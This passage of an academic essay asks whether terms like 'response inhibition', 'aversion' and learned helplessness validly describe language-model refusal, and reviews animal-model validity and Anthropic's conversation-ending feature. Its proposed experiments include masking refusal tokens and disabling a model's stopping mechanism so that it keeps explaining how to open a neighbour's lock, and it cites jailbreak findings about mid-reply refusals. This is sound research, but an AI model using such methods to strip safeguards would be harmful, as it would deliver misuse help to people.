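Replacement terms have problems too. Freire and colleagues list several proposed substitutes for "hallucination", including "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", and note that each carries its own metaphor. One group of researchers proposed replacing "digital twin" with "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", but another group objected that the new name also implied too close a likeness to the person.

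Even deliberately literal terms can be wrong. LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of plain substitutes in which a hallucination is "output divergence from training distribution". Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence given its training distribution, which is nearly the opposite. In their entry for "introspection", they write that a model does not access its internal states. That may be true in many cases, but it is a claim about how models work that has to be tested by experiment, and a deflationary term can assume such a claim without evidence, just as the name UNDERSTAND did.

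Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against two mistakes that critics of human terms are prone to. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study they describe, people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. By the same reasoning, a model may fail a flanker test only because it has trouble finding the middle letter.

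The other mistake, called mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the model's method differs from the human one. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people do it another way. So a model could be good at declining harmful requests without having anything like the brain circuits people use to stop a movement.

This is a good reply to anyone who denies that models can really refuse. It has less force against someone who doubts that refusal is response inhibition, because calling it response inhibition is a claim about how the refusal comes about. Millière and Rathkopf's position allows for this distinction. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research into models, as long as researchers don't treat every human feature as a requirement.

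Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the vocabulary, but they expect meanings to adjust as knowledge improves. For example, "alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner, and that origin doesn't mislead chemists today. But the adjustment can take a long time, and researchers are already measuring refusal.

### Constructs derived from model data

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by looking for patterns in models' scores before naming capabilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a way to extract capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results.

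Psychologists do this with people by fitting a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Applied to language models, the method tends to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects how large each model is. Computer scientists have instead predicted scores from scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but their approach ignores measurement error. Kearns combines the two. In simplified form, where the weights are numbers estimated from the data,

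capability = weight × log(model size) + whatever size does not explain

score = weight × capability + measurement error

Kearns fitted a statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. In this statistical model, an AI model's size affects its capabilities, its capabilities affect its benchmark scores, and an unreliable benchmark is not mistaken for a capability. This approach described the data more simply than the usual factor model and removed the factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law approach did.

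The proposal could help researchers study refusal, because Kearns' method would account for model size before looking for anything else that Stroop tests and refusal tests share. But how often a model refuses depends heavily on what its developer wanted, so the analysis would also have to account for differences in safety training. Otherwise a factor named "restraint" might only separate one company's models from another's.

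Researchers would still have to name the factors. If refusals, no-go errors and justified stops in DMAIC-Bench varied together, a researcher could call the common factor inhibition, caution or attention to instructions, and the scores would be consistent with any of these names.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) takes the opposite route and begins with human constructs. It keeps constructs that refer to experience, motivation or internal states only as far as a model's behaviour, explicit outputs or system-level functions can express them. "Perception", for example, means processing input and implies no experience. A category is usable if researchers can identify it, distinguish it from its neighbours and apply it consistently. These requirements are sensible, but consistent use does not make a category valid, because two people could agree perfectly on which replies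 show "inhibition" and both be wrong about what produced them.

### Labels and moral status

Borrowed words can also affect whether people think a model deserves moral consideration. Shevlin and Halina call some psychological terms "thick concepts", which both describe and evaluate something. Calling a system an agent, for example, may suggest that it can bear responsibility.

Calling a model's refusal "inhibition" suggests that the model had a wish and suppressed it. "Aversion" suggests that the request was unpleasant for the model, and so that the model might be able to suffer. "Filter" suggests neither. Freire and colleagues describe research on how people perceive minds, which distinguishes agency, including planning and self-control, from experience, including pain and pleasure. This distinction helps explain the difference between the words, because "inhibition" mainly attributes agency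 to the model and "aversion" mainly attributes experience, which matters most to whether something can be harmed.

In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat app. The models were to do this only when the user asked them to, or in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. They were not to do it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user could start a new conversation immediately afterwards.

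Anthropic explained the feature mainly in terms of the model's possible welfare. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, now or in the future, and was looking for precautions that would be easy to take in case it did. It also cited pre-release tests in which Claude Opus 4 preferred not to engage in harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic summarised this behaviour as an "aversion to harm".

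Another company could have released the same feature as a "session filter" that closes a chat after repeated violations. The user experience and test transcripts would have been the same, but few people would have asked whether the filter was suffering. The word "aversion" adds an interpretation to the transcripts. The later emotion-concepts experiments give that interpretation some support, but they do not show that the model felt anything unpleasant.

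LaCroix and colleagues' argument would count against Anthropic here, because the word "apparent" lets the company evoke distress without asserting it. But Anthropic's reason for the feature is that the model might suffer. A precaution against possible suffering makes no sense unless someone names the possibility, and the word "filter" would make it easy to overlook. Anthropic could more neutrally say that the model consistently chooses to end certain conversations and writes text that resembles distress, and that nobody knows whether it feels any. This gives the same reason for an easy precaution without using the word "aversion" as evidence.

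## Evidence that would support or defeat the analogy

Psychiatric terms for AI systems raise the same problem as "inhibition" and "aversion". Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire, and it scored in the range that means little or no anxiety in people. After it read about a traumatic event, such as a military ambush, its score rose to the range for high anxiety. A relaxation text then brought the score partway back down. GPT-4 may have been in a state like anxiety, or it may have given the answers that usually follow such a story.

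*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) argues that to decide between these readings, an experiment has to show that the system's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that the change fits one theory of the human process and not its rivals. The theories must be precise enough to predict the results of experiments.

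The standard also applies to refusal if we treat safety training as the history. We would then test whether safety training gave the model a process corresponding to response inhibition in people.

Researchers can establish a cause more easily in a model than in a person, because they can copy a model exactly. They can expose only one copy to a particular history, run both copies many times, and compare the results. They can also start a new conversation to see whether the change lasts. GPT-4's high score depended on the story in its context, so it would disappear in a new conversation, whereas a tendency to refuse that comes from training would remain. Comparing a model before and after safety training can therefore show that the training increased refusals, but not which part of the training did so or what process it created.

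### Forecasts and told copies

For a model trained on text, extrapolation from text is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Schulz and Scheuber test for it by having at least two models from other developers predict the result. These models read the same input and a description of what the experiment measures, then make one prediction for a person who read the input and another for a model that did.

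If the forecasts get the direction and size of the change right, researchers can't use the experiment to distinguish a state from a likely continuation of the text. The state could still be present, because a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts miss a change that recurs in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model, but not yet evidence of a state.

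Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the rise and fall that a person would show, including their approximate size. The forecasts missed two results. GPT-4's score fell after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this did not happen again when the researchers repeated the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score also fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast.

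A forecasting model can read a story but not another model's parameters. For changes made by training, Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a "told copy", which is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or a description of the training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, a description was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training did something that the description could not. The researchers first have to check that the told copy can use such descriptions on some other task, because a small model may not be able to.

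For refusal, the told copy would be a model without safety training that has the safety policy and some sample refusals in its prompt. In a similar setup, a prompt describing a polite assistant made the base model Pythia 12B refuse far more often, which suggests that a description alone can produce frequent refusal. A high refusal rate is therefore unlikely to distinguish a safety-trained model from the told copy, but the timing of a refusal, or what happens inside the model before it, might.

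### Learned helplessness

Even after researchers rule out extrapolation, several accounts of the human process may fit the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber's main example is learned helplessness, the passivity that Lee compared refusal to.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how the research began by accident. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 shocks, each paired with a tone. Most of the dogs later failed to learn that they could end a shock by jumping over a low hurdle.

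Seligman and Maier then compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was "yoked" to a dog in the first, so it received the same shocks, but pressing its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. In the later test, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape just as well as the dogs that had received none, while most of the yoked dogs did not learn to escape.

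Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered and had stopped trying. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviewed this theory alongside other explanations of the time. But passivity could instead be the default response to prolonged shock, a response that animals with control over the shock learn to suppress.

Both accounts predict the results for all three groups. If helplessness is learned, only the yoked dogs learned anything harmful. If passivity is the default, all the shocked dogs would have become passive had control not protected some of them. Behavioural experiments did not separate the two accounts for decades, and Baratta and colleagues admit that the original researchers did not consider the second one. The dogs with control behaved like dogs that had received no shocks, so only the yoked dogs seemed to need explaining.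 But the passivity lasted only two or three days, which is odd if the animals had learned a general lesson.

*Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (Amat, Baratta and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that distinguished between two accounts of helplessness. The experiment temporarily silenced part of rats' prefrontal cortex while they ended shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned, the rats should have behaved normally afterwards, because they had control and so learned nothing harmful. If passivity is the default and this region suppresses it, they should have become passive.

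The rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Silencing the region had no effect on yoked rats or on rats that received no shocks, so general damage can't explain the result. In *Activation of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex During an Uncontrollable Stressor*, Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008) instead activated the region during shocks that the rats could not control, and the rats later escaped well.

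Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, gave up their original theory because of the silencing experiment and later work. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, objects that the evidence for the new theory is not yet sufficient. But the two theories predicted different results for the silencing experiment, so it distinguished between them in a way that decades of observing behaviour had not.

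In later work, female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well as males, but control did not protect them. The females mainly used a brain system for habits, while the males used one that tracks which actions produce which outcomes. When researchers shifted the females towards the system the males used, control protected them too. Two groups of rats can therefore perform the same task equally well by different processes, so similar refusals from a person and a language model are very weak evidence of a shared process.

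### The audit of published studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one. Eleven fully met the requirement for showing a cause, and 25 partly met it. None of the studies of systems trained on text included a test that excluded extrapolation. In nine studies the problem didn't arise, because the system had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. In 13 studies, the researchers' own data supported an alternative explanation, usually because a description or instruction alone reproduced at least part of the change.

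Only three studies compared rival accounts, and none was conclusive. Fradkin and colleagues tested two accounts of disorganised speech in psychosis, and their results matched neither. Chalmers and colleagues compared accounts of depression by counting symptoms afterwards, without first working out what each account predicted.

The third study, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), applied the yoked design to language models. It trained pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game that involved choosing A or B twice. One copy's rewards depended on its choices, while the other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it chose. Both then learned a new game, and the copy that previously had control improved more in all eight pairs. Copies that had not learned from any rewards beforehand did about as well in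 the new game as the yoked copies, so lack of control had done little harm, as the revised theory of helplessness predicts.

The copies with control had also practised different answers, which might have helped them. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed the answers in advance so that both copies trained on the same ones, and the copy with control still learned faster in all 16 pairs. This experiment was well controlled, but it had no told copy, and learning a button game quickly is very different from overcoming passivity.

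The audit has weaknesses. Two language models coded the 43 studies, and no human coder has checked their work. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies, but less often on whether a study had excluded alternative explanations. Schulz's own study was also among the 43. Still, the main finding is easy to check, because a reader only needs to see whether each study reports a forecast or told copy.

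### What carries over from animal models

Researchers who use animals to study mental disorders commonly judge their models by three criteria that Paul Willner proposed in 1984. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) illustrates them with learned helplessness. Face validity is resemblance to the disorder, and helpless animals show many signs that resemble depression. Predictive validity is whether the model responds to the same treatments as the disorder. Several kinds of antidepressant reverse helplessness, and the tested drugs that don't help depressed people don't reverse it. Construct validity is whether the same explanation applies to the animal's behaviour and the human disorder.

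Face validity is of little use for a language model, because a model can produce human-like behaviour by extrapolating from text. Predictive validity has a similar problem, because a model can't take a drug, and if the treatment is a text, the model may write what people usually write after reading it. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely on construct validity.

Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, divide the criteria further, asking for example whether the cause and the mechanism are the same and whether the species is suitable. The biological requirements have no equivalent in a machine. The remaining criteria are whether the cause carries the same information, whether the same computation takes place, and whether that computation responds in the same way to interventions. To show an analogue of stopping, a model would have to receive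 information partway through an answer that it should not continue, cancel the answer by steps like those that produce stopping in people, and fail to cancel it when researchers disable those steps.

*Logical fallacies in animal model research* notes that there is no universally accepted standard for when an animal model is valid. Schulz and Scheuber's choice among these criteria is reasonable, but other researchers could defend a different choice.

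*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), which first appeared in 2025, provides further checks. Its "dual validity" framework combines two traditions, one concerned with what a score means and the other with whether a manipulation caused an effect. It lists more than twenty threats to a study of language models. In one study it cites, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

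Here is how some of these threats could arise in research on refusal:

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic substitution: a different process produces the expected output | A model writes "I had to stop myself" without having stopped anything |
| Contaminated items | The test prompts come from a public collection that the developer used in training |
| Confounded prompts | The harmful requests are also longer or blunter than the harmless ones |
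| Ability that the test conditions hide | A length limit ends the reply before the model would have broken off |
| Replies that are not independent | A researcher treats 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 people |

### A proposed test of refusal

The following design is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It applies the silencing experiment's approach to refusal by looking for cases where the rival accounts predict different results.

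A user asks how to open a combination lock without the code, and the model starts to answer. After 0, 10, 50 or 200 tokens, the researcher pauses it, adds a note that the lock is on a neighbour's shed, and lets it continue the same reply. In the comparison condition, the researcher instead adds a note that the lock is on the user's own shed, which interrupts the model equally but gives it no reason to stop.

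On a race account, one process writes the answer and a separate process, which the note triggers, cancels it. Let d be the number of tokens before the note, S the number of further tokens before the answer stops, and T the position of the key step, the one that makes the answer useful. The researcher can measure T in replies with the harmless note. Then

P(key step escapes) = P(T < d + S)

This is the formula from the stop-signal task, with tokens in place of milliseconds. Suppose S is 20, and the key step comes before token 20 in 4% of replies, before token 30 in 10%, before token 70 in 45% and before token 220 in 95%. These percentages are the predicted escape rates for notes that come after 0, 10, 50 and 200 tokens.

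On a choice account, the model continues at each token with whatever has the most support, and the note increases the support for refusing. No separate process cancels the answer. Grammar strongly favours finishing a sentence, so the model usually switches to refusing at the end of one. If sentences are about 25 tokens long, the escape rates might be 0%, 7%, 40% and 94%. These are so close to the race account's figures that escape rates alone could not be used to tell the two accounts apart. At the longer delays, most of the key steps that escape were already written before the note arrived.

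A persona account attributes the refusal to the character the model is playing. A cautious assistant would stop when it learned about the neighbour, while a careless one would carry on. This account conflicts with the other accounts only if it is meant as a complete explanation, since the character might also determine whether a brake operates.

Other measurements would separate the accounts better:

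| Measurement | Race | Choice | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of answer written after a note at 0, 10, 50 and 200 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0, 15, 12, 12 | 0, 15, 12, 12 |
| The same, when the note moves from the start of a 25-token sentence to its end | 20 → 20 | 25 → 0 | 25 → 0 |
| Activations after the note | The next step of the answer stays detectable until a separate signal cancels it | The next step fades as the refusal gains support | Harm registers in every character, but only some go on to refuse |
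| Replies in which the answer resumes if the model can't use refusal phrases | 10% | 85% | 20% |
| Refusals when the character changes from cautious to careless | 90% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 90% → 15% |

A researcher can make refusal phrases unavailable by removing them from the tokens the model may pick, without changing its activations. The answer should then come back if the refusal merely had more support than the answer, but not if a separate process has cancelled the answer.

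The inhibition reading would fail for this model if, after notes at 50 and 200 tokens, the model stopped only at the ends of sentences and resumed the answer as soon as refusal phrases were unavailable. Inhibition is most likely to appear after these late notes, because the model has certainly begun an answer by then. If it doesn't cancel the answer even in these cases, there is little reason to think it cancels one when it refuses from the first word.

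If the answer doesn't resume, the result would be less conclusive, because the answer may have been cancelled or the model may have selected a third option, such as changing the subject. To support inhibition, researchers would also have to find the part of the model that cancels the answer and disable it. The model should then carry on explaining how to open the neighbour's lock, even though it still represents the request as harmful and can still write refusals.

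A defender of the race account could reply that the race happens within the computation of a single token. S would then be close to zero, and counting tokens could not detect it. Researchers would have to look for the two processes in successive layers instead. This is a fair reply, but it removes the prediction that some of the answer still appears after the note, which is what makes the comparison with the stop-signal task testable in the output.

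Schulz and Scheuber's forecast also applies here. People often stop helping when they learn something bad about a request, and other models would surely predict that the tested model will too, so its stopping would be weak evidence. The effect of silencing part of its network would be harder for forecasting models to predict, because the text the tested model reads stays the same.

### Models that break off or take back an answer

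*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing method, which is to pause models at set points in their written reasoning about mathematics and programming problems and insert new information that changes the correct answer. Performance fell by up to 60% when the information came late. In about 80% of the new errors, the model had failed to check the update and take it into account.

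A model that keeps explaining the lock after 200 tokens may therefore have failed to use the note, in which case the result wouldn't show whether it can stop. The lock experiment needs another control, such as a note that the lock has four dials instead of three. If the model adjusts its instructions to that note but ignores the one about the neighbour, poor use of late information can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues could not interrupt commercial models in this way, so the experiment would probably have to use models with downloadable weights.

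*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals arriving partway through a reply tend to come after the current sentence ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku also finished its sentence before refusing in the "bomb" example. Both results fit the choice account better than a stop process that takes a fixed number of tokens.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models take back a finished answer. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They then selected wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked separately. Without prompting, the models took back at most about a quarter of these answers.

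Yang and Jia then found a direction in the activations that separated correct from incorrect answers to unrelated questions. Steering the models towards "incorrect" made them retract more than 70% of all their answers, and steering towards "correct" almost eliminated retraction. Retraction therefore seems to depend on the model's assessment of its answer at that moment. Retraction is closer to judgement than to a brake, because the answer is already complete and can no longer be cancelled. A model that breaks off its explanation of the lock might likewise be reassessing what it has written.

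Training could also affect the results. *Refuse without Refusal* includes instructions for rewriting safety examples so that every refusal comes at the beginning. A model trained on such examples has not been trained to refuse partway through a response. If it failed to stop after a late note, the cause might be the format of its training examples rather than the lack of a stop process. Researchers could check this by training two copies of a model on the same refusals, with the refusals at the start for one copy and at varying points for the other.

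Researchers could start from the rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) to measure where a model stops. The rubric records how a reply opens and where the model declines. For example, a reply that offers help with creative writing and then refuses to write fake reviews counts as opening with compliance. The rubric covers replies of at most 128 tokens, so the lock experiment would need a version that covers longer replies.

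### Limits and objections

If a model matched the race account on every measurement, this would show that two competing processes are enough to produce that pattern of stopping in that model. It would not show that people stop in the same way, which only experiments on people can establish. Researchers had to test the revised theory of helplessness separately in people. *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports one such test, in which scans of 21 people with a phobia of snakes showed that a similar brain region was more active before a snake video when they could control whether it played. A match would also leave open whether the model feels anything when it stops.

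The standard may reject true matches. A model that shared a human process would often behave as text about people predicts, and Schulz and Scheuber would not count that behaviour as evidence for the account. They accept this risk because they consider a false claim about a human process worse, but they have not measured how often the standard errs. If an account is well described in text, only interventions inside the model are likely to count as evidence. Those interventions require components that researchers can tell apart, which current models rarely have.

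The claim that refusal plays the same role in models as in people doesn't need evidence of a shared mechanism, since a pharmacist and a model can share a role whatever happens inside them. Lin supports this point to some extent. In the dual-validity framework, stronger claims need more evidence, and researchers should look for "computational analogs" that keep a construct's role without assuming a human mechanism. The claim about role still requires researchers to measure whether refusals actually keep dangerous help from the people who would misuse it. Calling refusal "response inhibition" also requires evidence about mechanism, because that term describes how a response fails to occur as well as what the failure achieves.

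The race model fits people less well when a task takes more thought, so it might fail to describe people explaining how to open the lock, just as it might fail to describe a language model. The lock experiment should therefore include people who type their answers and receive the same notes at corresponding points. If they also finished their sentences before stopping, the language model's doing so would no longer count against the analogy. The result would instead suggest that the race model is the wrong account of how people stop writing.
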